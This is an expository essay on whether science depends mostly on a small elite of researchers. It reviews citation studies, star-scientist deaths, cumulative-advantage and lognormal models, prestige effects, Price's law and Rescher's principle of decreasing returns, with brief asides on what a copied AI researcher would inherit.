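The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the hypothesis on physics in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). According to Nintil, they took the most-cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looked up the people whose work it cited. About 60% of the citations went to the 21% of physicists who worked in the top nine departments, and 70% went to the 26% who had won at least one award. Per head, physicists in the top departments received five to six times as many citations as those elsewhere, and award winners received six to seven times as many as physicists without awards.

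The roughly 8% of researchers with more than 60 citations received 43% of the references. This is partly true by definition, since anyone with many citations must appear in many reference lists. Departments and awards are better evidence because they are separate from the citation count, although prestige may still affect whom physicists cite.

The Coles then examined papers in *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal. Even papers with little impact drew disproportionately on the work of the elite. Most of the journal's articles had little influence, and 47% of those from 1963 were cited at most once in the 1966 index. The Coles concluded that a small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries rest. They suggested that physics might advance as quickly with far fewer new researchers. Stephen Cole dropped this idea after he and Meyer studied the growth of the field.

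They also had evidence that citations reflected more than fame. In the 1961 index, physicists who won a Nobel Prize between 1957 and 1961 averaged 42 citations and those who won between 1961 and 1965 averaged 62, compared with 5.5 for other scientists. The prize could not have caused the later winners' high counts, because they had not yet won it.

The Coles' argument is weakest where it infers that rarely cited physicists are unnecessary. About 40% of the references in their sample of top papers still went to physicists outside the top nine departments. The Coles answered that these physicists are easier to replace. They argued that many others could have done the work of someone whom Murray Gell-Mann, a leading particle theorist, cited once, but few could have done Gell-Mann's. That is plausible, but reference lists show only who did the work, not who else could have done it.

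### What reference lists leave out

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts objected in the 1980s that reference lists omit many of the influences on a paper. If a paper builds on ten earlier ones, later authors may cite only the new paper, so one author gets credit that eleven earned. Scientists also use ideas and methods without citing them. If these omissions mostly affect little-known people, citation studies will make the elite look more important than it is.

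In the literature on the Ortega hypothesis, for example, Hoerman and Nowicke found that the Coles had quoted Ortega with the wrong page numbers and altered wording, and that later authors repeated the mistakes. Those authors had evidently taken the passage from the Coles or from someone who had copied them. They credited Ortega in their reference lists with an influence that belonged to the Coles, sometimes without mentioning the Coles.

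The Coles replied in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis* (1987), and other researchers also defended citation counts as a rough guide. Nintil, which largely sides with the Coles, argues that the omissions would overturn their conclusion only if the missing influences were important, were spread among more people than the recorded ones, and came from people who were hard to replace. The second condition may well fail. Biologists constantly use PCR, a method for copying DNA, without citing the paper that introduced it, so adding all the missing references could make citations even more concentrated. Nobody knows which kind of omission is more common, so the objection makes the size of the elite's contribution uncertain without showing that it is small.

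Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* They took the papers that 6,578 journals published in 2003, including about 249,000 in the life sciences and 367,000 in the physical sciences. They also took the papers from 1996 onwards that these cited, and ranked both sets by citations over five years. They reasoned that if the Ortega hypothesis was right, highly cited and less cited papers should cite work of medium impact equally often. If the Newton hypothesis was right, the top 1% of papers should cite other top papers more often than less cited papers do.

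The results supported the Newton hypothesis in all four broad fields studied. Nintil reads the study's chart for the life sciences as showing that more than half of the references in the top 1% of papers went to others in that group. The contrast was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical sciences and especially the social sciences, where the database covered only 3% of the references.

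To check whether researchers were simply citing papers that were already popular, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too recent for researchers publishing in 2003 to know how many citations they would receive. The pattern barely changed, so it is unlikely that researchers were following citation counts. They could still have recognized a famous name on a new paper. A fashionable topic could also produce the same pattern, because its papers cite one another and all gain citations.

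The study also ranked papers rather than people, so a paper in the top 1% may be the one great success of an otherwise ordinary scientist. Leading papers can still depend on ordinary work even if they cite leading work more often than other papers do. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that a notable share of the references in top papers went to medium-impact research, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it.

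### What happens when a star scientist dies

Removing a field's leading scientists from a map of who cites whom is one way to estimate how much the field depends on them. Information Matters' *The Growing Divide in Scientific Attention* (2025) describes a study that did this and found that the remaining authors split into more weakly connected fragments. But this method assumes that nobody would have taken the missing scientists' place. Actual deaths offer a better test because colleagues and rivals can respond to them.

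*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. It is usually hard to tell whether a star makes collaborators more productive or just chooses productive people to work with. An unexpected death removes the star but leaves the collaborators' own ability unchanged. If their output then falls more than that of similar scientists whose star collaborators are still alive, the likely reason is the loss of the star.

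The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The losses depended more on how close their research was to the star's than on whether they worked near the star or had close social ties. This suggests that they mainly lost a source of ideas. If a star had 40 equally productive collaborators, a fall of 5% to 8% would equal losing the whole output of two or three of them, on top of the papers the star would have written.

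A star who helps close colleagues may also hold back other people. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to a star's research areas after the star died. Collaborators published fewer papers in those areas, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The outsiders had probably been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active.

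So a top researcher is hard to replace for people working on the same problems, but other capable scientists can take over much of the field's work and sometimes move it in better directions. A star's citation count is therefore a poor estimate of what science would lose without that person, because some of the credit would have gone to others. The Coles' claim that leading scientists have few substitutes is too strong for whole fields, at least in the life sciences.

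The deaths are weaker evidence about the most original discoveries. A star's published results, methods and former students remain after the death, so the field loses only the work the star had yet to do. To find out how long science would have waited for the star's earlier discoveries, we would need a comparison with a field the star had never entered.

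## Why do a few scientists produce so much?

A copy of a leading scientist would match the original only if the original's output came from abilities that the copy also has. If it came from a well-equipped laboratory, a famous name or a run of good luck, the copy would start without those advantages. Close colleagues lose something when a star scientist dies, but that loss doesn't show where the star's own advantage came from. Some explanations assume that people start out identical and that early success brings more success. Others assume lasting differences in ability, which may multiply one another or combine with luck.

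### Success breeds success

Cumulative advantage is a process in which past success raises the chance of further success. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of it in science and called it the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) separate two parts of his argument in *Matthew*. Well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for work of the same quality. Their standing also brings them money, equipment and good students, which improve the work itself.

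Price turned the idea into a game. Each player has an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red counts as a success, such as a published paper, and the player puts the ball back along with another red one. Drawing black ends the player's turn. After n successes the urn holds n + 1 red balls and one black ball, so

chance of another success = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Suppose 1,000 people play. Half draw black at once and finish with nothing. Two thirds of the other 500 succeed again, which leaves 333, and three quarters of those succeed a third time, which leaves 250. The fractions cancel as they multiply (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4), so out of N players, N/(n + 1) reach at least n successes. Subtracting those who go on to n + 1 gives the number who stop at exactly n:

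N/((n + 1)(n + 2))

For large n this is close to N/n², which is Lotka's law with an exponent of 2.

| Successes so far (n) | Chance of another | Players who reach n | Players who stop at n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 500 | 167 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 333 | 83 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 250 | 50 |
| 9 | 10/11 | 100 | 9 |
| 99 | 100/101 | 10 | 0.1 |

On average, one of the thousand players reaches 999 successes. That player has no more talent than the 500 who finish with none, because everyone starts with the same urn.

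A thousand copies of the winner's original urn would repeat the game, and half would again finish with nothing. But a copy of the urn as it stood at the end, with 1,000 red balls and one black, would almost certainly succeed on the next draw. The value of a copy therefore depends on what the red balls represent, because a copied scientist would keep the techniques learned on earlier projects but not the grants, the assistants or a name that editors recognize.

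In an older urn devised by the mathematician George Pólya, drawing a black ball adds another black ball, so failure makes further failure more likely. Price dropped this rule because he regarded not publishing as a "non-event". He thought much of the data fitted the first half of the verse from Matthew without the second, in which those who have little lose even that.

A game in which one failure ends a career is not realistic, but Price got the same curve from a second model in which authors keep publishing and newcomers keep arriving. Each newcomer starts with one paper, and further papers go to authors in proportion to the number they already have. The Lotka exponent then depends on the average number of papers per author:

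α = 2 + 1/(average − 1)

Lotka's chemists averaged 3.3 entries each. Given only that average, the model predicts that 59% of them had a single entry, and the actual figure was 58%. The model is less accurate for prolific chemists, predicting a little over 300 with ten or more entries when Lotka found 484.

Much of the inequality in the second model comes from seniority. When α is close to 2, an author's expected number of papers grows in proportion to the size of the field. Someone who joined when the field was a tenth of its present size has about ten papers on average, while a new arrival has one. A copy of an AI researcher would start as a new arrival if it didn't have the original's advantages.

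### Abilities that multiply

The physicist William Shockley proposed in 1957 that the inequality comes from differences in ability. In publication records from large laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven, he found that the number of papers per person followed a lognormal distribution. In a typical case from this work, described in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968), more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years, and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers.

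Differences this large are unusual in human performance. In *Productivity of a Scientist*, Dashun Wang and Albert-László Barabási compare them with the 100-metre final at the 2016 Olympics. Usain Bolt won in 9.81 seconds, about 1% less than the third-place runner's 9.91, whereas one scientist can easily publish ten times as much as another.

Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper requires a person to clear several hurdles in a row. The scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognize a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, have the determination to submit the paper, and make the changes that referees want. Failure at any one of these means no paper. The rate of publication is therefore proportional to the product of eight probabilities:

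output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

If a project has eight hurdles, a scientist with a 60% chance of clearing each one completes 1.7% of projects, while a scientist with a 90% chance completes 43%. The second scientist is only 50% better at each hurdle, but has a completion rate about 26 times as high (1.5^8).

Multiplying many independent factors leads to a lognormal distribution because the logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve.

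However, the 26-fold example requires someone who is better at all eight steps, and such people are rare if the skills are independent. Suppose that being one standard deviation above average in a skill makes a person 50% better at it. With independent skills, someone one standard deviation above average in overall output produces about three times the typical amount. If the skills always rose and fell together, that person would produce 26 times as much as is typical. In this model, large gaps in output therefore require either wide differences in each skill or a common cause, such as intelligence or drive, that raises several skills together.

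Pay varies much less than output. According to Wang and Barabási, Shockley observed that the best-paid employees earned at most 50–100% more than their colleagues. They note that people often use his argument to justify high salaries for stars.

A copy would inherit the whole 26-fold advantage if all eight probabilities measured only ability, but some of them also depend on where the scientist works. Good colleagues suggest problems and catch mistakes before a referee does, and an experienced laboratory manager can keep a project going that would otherwise fail. Publication records reflect both the scientist's skill and this help.

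### The same curve without any talent

Shockley's arithmetic works just as well if the eight factors are lucky breaks. If 10,000 identical scientists each toss eight coins, and every head multiplies a scientist's output by 1.5, about 39 of them will get eight heads and produce 26 times as much as the 39 or so who get none. The distribution of output is close to lognormal, although all the scientists are equally able. A copy of a scientist who got eight heads would toss the coins again, most likely get about four heads, and have a typical output.

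An inverse-square law, too, fits more than one explanation. Price derived it by assuming identical players, but it would also appear if everyone's output reflected fixed ability and ability followed an inverse-square law. Nintil describes a mixed explanation, proposed by Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin in 1976, in which scientists differ only slightly in talent and luck determines which of them become prominent.

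Wang and Barabási point out that telling a power law from a lognormal distribution often takes a lot of data, more than Lotka had. Better data could show which curve fits, but not why, because talent or luck can produce either curve. To separate talent from luck, researchers have to follow the same scientists over time or find cases in which a scientist's circumstances changed but their ability did not.

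### Skill and luck within a career

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues followed 2,887 physicists, as well as scientists in other fields. They scored each paper by its citations after ten years and found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers, which they call the random-impact rule. The physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and the chemist John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

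Most scientists publish their most-cited paper in the first twenty years of their careers because that is when they write most of their papers. Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers but kept the publication dates the same. The shuffled careers peaked at the same times as the real ones.

If a breakthrough brought a scientist better students and more attention, which is one form of cumulative advantage, later papers should be cited more than earlier ones. Sinatra and colleagues found no such rise, although high-impact scientists almost tripled their yearly number of papers over their careers. Success may therefore have helped them write more papers, but it doesn't seem to have made each paper more influential.

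Sinatra and colleagues first tried to explain these careers by chance alone. In their model, every paper's citations come from the same distribution, whoever wrote it, so scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model reproduced the random position of the best paper in a career, but it gave the wrong relation between how many papers a scientist writes and how often the best one is cited. It also could not explain why scientists with a very highly cited paper tended to have well-cited papers in general.

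They then added a personal factor:

citations after ten years = Q × p

Here p is luck, drawn anew for each paper from a distribution that is the same for all scientists. Q is specific to each scientist and stays constant throughout their career. With a Q of 2, every paper gets twice the citations it would get with the same luck and a Q of 1. In the model, p, Q and the number of papers each person writes are all lognormal. The table shows the estimated spread of each factor in multiples of its median.

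| Factor | Variance of its logarithm | One standard deviation above the median | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck of a single paper (p) | 0.93 | 2.6 times | 9.4 times |
| Number of papers | 0.33 | 1.8 times | 3.8 times |
| Personal factor (Q) | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |

For a single paper, luck matters much more than Q, but over a career luck mostly averages out because each paper gets a new draw. At the model's median of about 28 papers per scientist, luck would account for less than a tenth of the variation in total citations, on a logarithmic scale, if Q and the number of papers varied as they do in the table. People with a high Q also tend to write more papers. Sinatra and colleagues call this link slight, but their estimates imply a correlation of about 0.34, roughly as strong as many well-known relationships in social science.

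*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that the random-impact rule and the Q model also describe creative work outside science. A high Q requires consistently strong work, not just one hit.

The main difficulty is that Q may not measure only ability. Sinatra and colleagues describe it as a scientist's ability to take advantage of available knowledge, but they calculate it from citations. Anything that raises the citations of all of a person's papers, such as a rich laboratory, a fashionable specialty or a famous name, will therefore raise Q. The model they rejected also used a weak form of luck, which affects each paper separately, so they did not test luck that stays with a person.

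*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an alternative explanation that does not rely on talent. It starts from an older model in which a scientist writing a paper cites a few earlier papers at random and copies some of their references. Papers that already have many citations appear in more reference lists, so other people copy them more often. The original model did not match the findings about Q, but simulations of an upgraded version gave results similar to those findings. A consistent record of highly cited papers is therefore not enough to prove that their author has unusual ability, although the simulations don't prove that scientists cite at random.

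Job moves provide some evidence that Q does not only reflect where a scientist works. Fortunato and colleagues describe research that found no systematic rise or fall in the impact of scientists' work after they changed institutions, even when the new institution ranked much higher or lower. But scientists who move can take their grants, collaborators and reputation with them, so the comparison controls only for the institution itself.

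### Do the same people stay at the top?

Lasting ability should keep the same scientists among the most productive for decades. Kwiek and Szymula tested this in *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* on about 325,000 scientists in 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. At each of three career stages, they put the most productive 20% of each discipline in a top class and the least productive 20% in a bottom class.

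About 60% of the people in the top class were still there at the next career stage, three times the share expected by chance. Only 1.6% of the early-career bottom class had reached the top class by mid-career, and only 2.6% of the mid-career bottom class reached it later. The pattern barely changed when Kwiek and Szymula divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so large teams do not explain it.

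The "sacred spark" hypothesis is an alternative to cumulative advantage. It holds that scientists differ from the start in their ability and motivation to do creative research. Persistent differences in output are not enough to decide between the two explanations, and neither are persistent citation rankings among younger scientists.

Between early and mid-career, 60.2% of the top class kept their place, and 60.1% did so between mid-career and late career. The share staying in the bottom class fell from 55.9% to 47.0%. If advantages kept accumulating, both shares should have risen, so this is weak evidence for stable differences between people over growing advantages. But Kwiek and Szymula judged late-career productivity on only five years of papers, which makes the last ranking less reliable and could hide some increase in how fixed positions became.

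The study also leaves out everyone who stopped publishing after less than 25 years. If many of them left because of a bad start, these figures understate how much early luck matters. Even among those who stayed, about 37% of the late-career top class had been in the middle class in mid-career. Kwiek and Szymula also cite an Italian study of 2,883 top performers, in which only about a third kept that rank through three consecutive four-year periods.

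### How much does prestige add?

Famous scientists may get more citations because they are famous, or they may be famous because their work is better. Merton illustrated the problem with the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. Whoever would have held a 41st seat may be as good as the members but has none of their prestige.

Azoulay and colleagues tried to make a similar comparison. They studied 424 American life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. An appointment is a major honour and brings a large research budget. Papers the investigators wrote afterwards received about 10 more citations, or 12% more, than papers by similar scientists who had won early-career prizes. But some of those papers may really have been better, because the investigators now had more money. When Azoulay and colleagues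 compared only papers from the same journal, the difference shrank by more than a third.

To isolate the effect of prestige, they looked at papers the investigators had published before their appointments. An appointment cannot improve a paper already in print, so any later jump in citations must come from how people see the paper. They tried to pair each paper with one by an early-career prize winner from the same journal and year, with about the same number of authors and nearly the same number of citations up to the appointment, and found matches for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

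The charts showed no gain from the honour for papers at least two years old at the time of the appointment. Papers published in the year before the appointment received 24 more citations over the next ten years than the matched papers, which averaged 68. That would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. The gain was larger for papers in less prestigious journals, papers on newer topics and papers by younger investigators. Readers seem to rely on an author's standing mainly when they have little other evidence of a paper's quality.

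MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* quotes Azoulay as saying that the effect of status is not "overwhelming". This may be partly because the scientists being compared had all won prizes already. The study therefore measures the effect of going from successful to eminent, which could be smaller than the effect of going from unknown to successful.

Names certainly affect attention in some settings. Azoulay and colleagues describe Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack's study of proposals for internet standards. Announcements of these proposals sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." more or less at random. People were less likely to download a proposal when this hid a high-status author than when it hid a low-status one.

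At the very top, more fame doesn't seem to raise citations. Nintil reports a 2020 study by Li and colleagues, which found that the average citations of laureates' papers fell by about 11% after a Nobel Prize and later recovered. The laureates moved into new fields around that time, which may explain the drop. Early in their careers, long before the prize, they had produced highly cited papers at more than six times the rate of a comparison group.

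Money may accumulate more than citations do. Nintil also describes a 2018 study, by Thijs Bol and colleagues, of a Dutch grant for young scientists. Eight years later, the winners had received three times as much funding as the applicants who lost and were twice as likely to have become full professors. Between 10% and 26% of the gap arose because the losers became less likely to apply for more funding. Nintil cautions that the winners already had stronger records, so the grant did not cause the whole difference. Still, two applicants of similar ability could end up with laboratories of very different sizes, and the one with the larger laboratory would publish more.

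### What a copy would inherit

A copy would inherit the original's knowledge and skills, including any the original had the chance to learn only because of an early success, but not the original's laboratory, reputation or luck with past papers. How much of the original's record a copy could repeat therefore depends partly on how the original was chosen.

In the Q model, a single success can be misleading. Suppose someone copies a researcher who wrote a paper with ten times the median number of citations. Only about 18% of the variance in a paper's citations, on a logarithmic scale, comes from Q, so the best estimate of the researcher's Q is 10^0.18, or about 1.5 times the median. The copies would write papers with about 1.5 times the usual citations, because the rest of the tenfold success was luck specific to that paper.

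A long record is a much better guide. If a scientist's 28 papers typically get three times the median number of citations, the best estimate of Q is about 2.6 times the median. Part of that may still be due to reputation. Azoulay and colleagues found that prestige raised citations by about a third at most, and removing that much would leave a Q of about 1.9 times the median. This figure is rough because nobody has measured how much of Q comes from a scientist's equipment and colleagues.

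The number of papers a scientist produces is harder to reproduce in a copy than their quality. A professor whose name appears on twenty papers a year usually has students and staff who do most of the experiments, and a copy of the professor alone could not keep up that rate. An AI researcher would be limited in the same way if it needed computing power or experiments that its owner could not provide for every copy. But its owner could test it on several hundred problems before copying it. If luck varied as much between problems as it does between papers, 300 trials would remove nearly all of it from the estimate of skill, and few human scientists write that many papers.

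## Does the number of eminent scientists lag behind the size of the field?

According to the eminence claim, the number of first-rate scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists, so hiring more scientists is a poor way to get more first-rate ones. The claim is plausible if eminence means holding one of a limited number of honours. If eminence means reaching a fixed standard, there is little evidence for the claim, and in the best-known test the number of eminent scientists grew in proportion to the field.

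### The elite's numbers and the elite's output

The arithmetic of Price's law doesn't support the idea that a larger field gets relatively less from its best people, though people sometimes read the law that way. Suppose authors average five papers each, however large the field becomes.

| Authors (N) | Papers | Core (√N) | Papers by the core | Papers per core member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 10 | 250 | 25 |
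| 10,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 25,000 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,500,000 | 2,500 |

When the field grows from 100 authors to 10,000, the core grows only tenfold, but each member writes ten times as many papers. The core's output therefore grows a hundredfold, just as the field does. If N authors average m papers each, then

papers by the core = mN/2

papers per core member = m√N/2

An elite that grows more slowly than its field can therefore keep writing half of the literature if its members become ever more productive. Hardly anyone could write 2,500 papers, which is one reason large fields don't follow Price's law. But a large field that did follow it would get as much from its elite, relative to its size, as a small field does.

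The same goes for important work, if the core always supplies the 70–80% of it that Price guessed.

### What would make the number lag

The number of eminent people grows in proportion to the field as long as the standard for eminence is fixed and newcomers are as able as their predecessors. This is true whether ability has a heavy-tailed or a bell-shaped distribution.

The eminence claim can hold at a fixed standard only if newcomers are much weaker than the people already in the field. When a field grows from 10,000 people to 20,000, the square root rises from 100 to 141, so the second 10,000 people add only 41 eminent scientists to the first 100. That could happen if the most able people entered first, which is an assumption in models of falling ability among entrants.

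The other possibility is that the standard rises. Suppose ability follows the same bell curve in fields of every size, and people call the top √N researchers eminent. In a field of 100, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above average. It rises to 2.33 in a field of 10,000 and 3.09 in a field of a million. Someone two standard deviations above average would rank about second in the field of 100 and be clearly eminent. In the field of 10,000, the same person would rank about 230th and miss the cutoff, even though the newcomers are no weaker on average than anyone else.

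Price's evidence came from historical growth rates. According to The New York Review of Books, he found that science as a whole doubles every 10 to 15 years, while very good work and the number of very good scientists double every 20. Under a square-root rule, the field must quadruple for the number of very good scientists to double, which takes 20 years if the field doubles every 10 years but 30 if it doubles every 15. Price's figures therefore fit the rule only if science doubles every 10 years. If it doubles every 15, the number of very good scientists grows as the 0.75 power of the field's size. Growth rates can't show whether the newcomers were weaker or the judges stricter.

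Price's conclusions about cost depend heavily on the exponent relating the number of good scientists to the total. Under his square-root rule, tripling the number of good scientists takes nine times as many scientists overall. If costs rise as the square of that total, the increase takes 81 times as much money, which the review puts at more than twice the American national product. If the number of good scientists instead grows in proportion to the total, tripling it takes only nine times as much money. The review puts research spending at 2% of national product, so spending would rise to 18%, which is enormous but not impossible.

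### Eminence as a limited number of places

Some kinds of eminence have a fixed number of places, like the 40 seats in the French Academy, so the number of eminent people stays constant as the field grows. If a field instead adds places as fast as it adds people, the number keeps pace. Square-root growth lies between these two cases, but nothing about prizes or academies makes it more likely than any other rate in between.

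The number of top places in economics is close to fixed, because economists attach great weight to publishing in five leading journals. *Persistent Inequality in Publishing in Economics* (Dahis, 2026) reports that the number of economists has grown almost sixfold since 1990. Newcomers mostly publish in lower-ranked journals, while established authors continue to dominate the top ones. The top 1% of authors had 38.4% of the credit for articles in the five journals in 1990 and 78.3% in 2025. New journals have reduced the concentration only slightly.

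Part of this rise comes from measuring the elite as a percentage of the field. Suppose there were 1,000 economists in 1990, so the top 1% was ten people. If 5,000 more joined and never published in the five journals, the top 1% would become 60 people, all from the original thousand. These 60 would have a larger share of the credit than the original ten did, even if nobody published more than before. Using the reported shares, the average member of the top 1% in this example would go from 3.8% of the credit to 1.3%, even though the group's total share rose.

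Incumbents may hold the best places because newcomers are weaker, or because readers have too little time. Dahis favours the second explanation, using a model in which people faced with too many papers rely on names they know. As the field grows, citations concentrate on established work, but the citation premium for papers by top authors over similar papers by others has shrunk. If top authors had been pulling further ahead in quality, that premium would probably have grown. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that counts of articles in the five journals understate the current number of able economists.

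### Rescher's scale of importance

Rescher's argument in *Scientific Progress* (1978) is about findings, so it could hold even if newcomers were as able as ever. He took over the square-root rule for important results, calling it Rousseau's law, and placed it on a scale of quality. If Q is the total number of results, the number at a given level of quality is Q raised to some power, and the power gets smaller as the level gets higher. A power of 1 would include every result, while a power of 0.5 gives the important ones. For first-rate results, he replaced the power with a logarithm:

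first-rate results ∝ log Q

The table shows how much these rules differ. The last column gives only relative numbers, because the formula doesn't specify how many first-rate results a field starts with.

| All results (Q) | Power 0.75 | Power 0.5 (important) | log₁₀ Q (first-rate, relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 6 |

Going from 10,000 results to a million multiplies the important ones by ten but increases the first-rate ones by only 50%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* explains that, under Rescher's law, the growth of knowledge is inversely proportional to the volume of information already at hand. The millionth result therefore adds a hundredth as much as the ten-thousandth did. If the volume of information grows exponentially, knowledge grows at a steady rate, because each doubling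 adds the same amount. If a field stopped expanding and produced the same number of papers every year, first-rate findings would become steadily rarer.

Rescher explained the slowdown mainly by the cost of instruments. Scientists first find what their existing equipment can reveal, then need more powerful equipment to go further, and each new level of technology costs many times more than the last. He called this an arms race against nature. On this account, scientists would find less for each unit of effort even if they were as good as their predecessors.

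Price himself had conjectured in 1965 that the logarithm of the number of authors or journals measures the extent of a field's "hard core" literature. He drew an analogy with the psychological rule that the felt strength of a sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus. A logarithm grows much more slowly than the square root he had proposed two years earlier. Both rules fit a remark in Merton and Garfield's foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the 1986 edition of Price's book, that he liked to speak of "laws" where others might say "hypotheses".

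All of Rescher's levels depend on distinguishing important results from ordinary ones. Long after his book appeared, Rescher wrote in *Importance in Scientific Discovery* (2001) that there was effectively no systematic investigation of how to do this. His *Quality Retardation* (2006) restates the principle that higher-quality elites grow more slowly, and treats citations and the space a text gives to a subject as rough signs of importance. But a textbook can't double in length every 15 years, so if important results are the ones that textbooks discuss at length, their number will lag behind the literature however good the new results are.

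The law's name is no evidence for it either. In his reply to Furner, Ronald Rousseau cited a political passage from *The Social Contract*. In it, Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that a government needs more strength as the population grows. He then imagines someone "wishing to ridicule this system" by calculating the size of the government as the square root of the population. He answers that he used numbers only as an example and that geometrical precision has no place in moral calculations. After reading this, Furner concluded that the evidence for crediting the philosopher with the law was "None".

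The attribution predates Rescher, since Zipf called it frequent in 1949. But in the preface to *Epistemetrics* (Rescher, 2006), Rescher says that he attaches thinkers' names to his principles for "mnemonic vividness", and that their work sometimes only suggests the idea.

### A test on young physicists

Hiring by American physics departments rose sharply in the early 1960s and then fell just as sharply, which provided a natural test of the eminence claim. If extra recruits are weaker, the share of good physicists should drop in the boom and recover in the slump. A steady trend, such as a gradual change in citation habits, would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

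For *Little science, big science revisited*, Cole and Meyer counted the new assistant professors whom PhD-granting departments appointed each year from 1963 to 1975, then looked for citations to their published work. The share whose work was cited at least once within three years of appointment stayed roughly constant. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute to the advance of knowledge is a linear function of the number who enter science.

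The count covers only two leading journals, *Physical Review* and *Physical Review Letters*. According to Nintil, new journals appeared during the period, and including them would have raised everyone's citations for reasons unrelated to quality.

One citation is a very low threshold for eminence, since future Nobel laureates averaged 62 in a single year. Nintil also quotes figures for the people hired between 1963 and 1965. Over 11 years, 376 of them (45%) received no citations, so a majority received at least one, and 212 (25%) received five or more for work from at least one of the four periods studied.

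The share of recruits who clear a low bar can stay almost constant while the share who clear a high bar falls. Suppose that yearly hiring doubles and the number of future eminent physicists rises by only 41%, as the eminence claim predicts. If they were 1% of recruits before, they would now be 0.71%. If ability follows a bell curve, this would happen if the ability of the whole intake dropped by about an eighth of a standard deviation. With the same drop, 45% of recruits would clear a bar that half used to clear. The 376 uncited physicists imply an intake of about 280 a year, and in a group that size chance alone typically moves such a share by three percentage points. Cole and Meyer could therefore easily have missed the five-point fall in any one year, though a larger or longer decline would have been hard to miss.

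The test is even weaker if only exceptional people are scarce. A department that had hired every potential Nobel laureate could keep recruiting competent physicists whose papers each received a citation or two. The share of recruits with a citation would stay the same while the share of future laureates fell.

Cole and Meyer did show that departments weren't running out of capable physicists, even at the height of the boom. They wrote that their data did not support Price's assumption, and they attributed the later decline in the number of talented young physicists to a tighter job market. That explanation makes sense if the number of good recruits depends on the total number of recruits.

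Nintil adds that a constant share could also mean that departments cannot tell the good candidates from the best. If they could, they should have been able to keep only the strongest when hiring slumped, and the share with citations should have risen. The data are also consistent with most of the extra physicists having contributed little, because they contributed about as much per head as earlier recruits, many of whom had also contributed little.

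### A test on the nineteenth century

Evidence from a much longer period supports Rescher more. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, used publication data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics to compare growth at different levels of quality, and found that higher levels grew more slowly. The logarithmic rule held except in the disciplines' early phases, when a square root seemed to fit better.

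The two rules are hardest to tell apart in the early phases. Whenever a total doubles, its square root rises by 41%, but the rise in its logarithm depends on the starting size: 30% when the total goes from 10 to 20, and less than 8% when it goes from 10,000 to 20,000. A modest difference in the early counts could therefore favour either rule, but the later counts are strong evidence against a square root for first-rate work.

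One of Wagner-Döbler's checks compares a count of 90 with a total of 2,286. On Rescher's scale, 90 is about the 0.58 power of the total, between the 0.50 power (48) and the 0.75 power (331). But a single pair of numbers can't show a rate of growth, because 90 is also 3.9% of 2,286, and a field in which that percentage never changed would pass the same check. The comparison over time is the real evidence. If the logarithmic rule held exactly, each tenfold increase in the workforce would add the same number of first-rate contributors, but the number added fluctuated widely. Wagner-Döbler took this as a sign that science progresses in cycles.

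Mathematics and physics followed the same pattern. Rescher's explanation fits mathematics poorly, because mathematicians didn't need ever more expensive instruments. In mathematics, at least, the pattern must have had another cause, such as a shortage of good problems, weaker recruits, or a limit on how many names historians can treat as first-rate. However, the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms grew at least in proportion to the effort, so mathematicians did not slow down by every measure. Wagner-Döbler therefore suggested reading the principle as one of scientific "mass production".

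These results don't necessarily conflict with Cole and Meyer's, because the two studies used different thresholds of quality. Rescher's scale runs from a power of 1, for all results, to a logarithm, for first-rate ones. Physicists with a single citation belong near the all-results end, where he would expect almost linear growth. The nineteenth-century results come from near the first-rate end. So the number of useful physicists may well grow in proportion to the field while the number of first-rate ones grows much more slowly.

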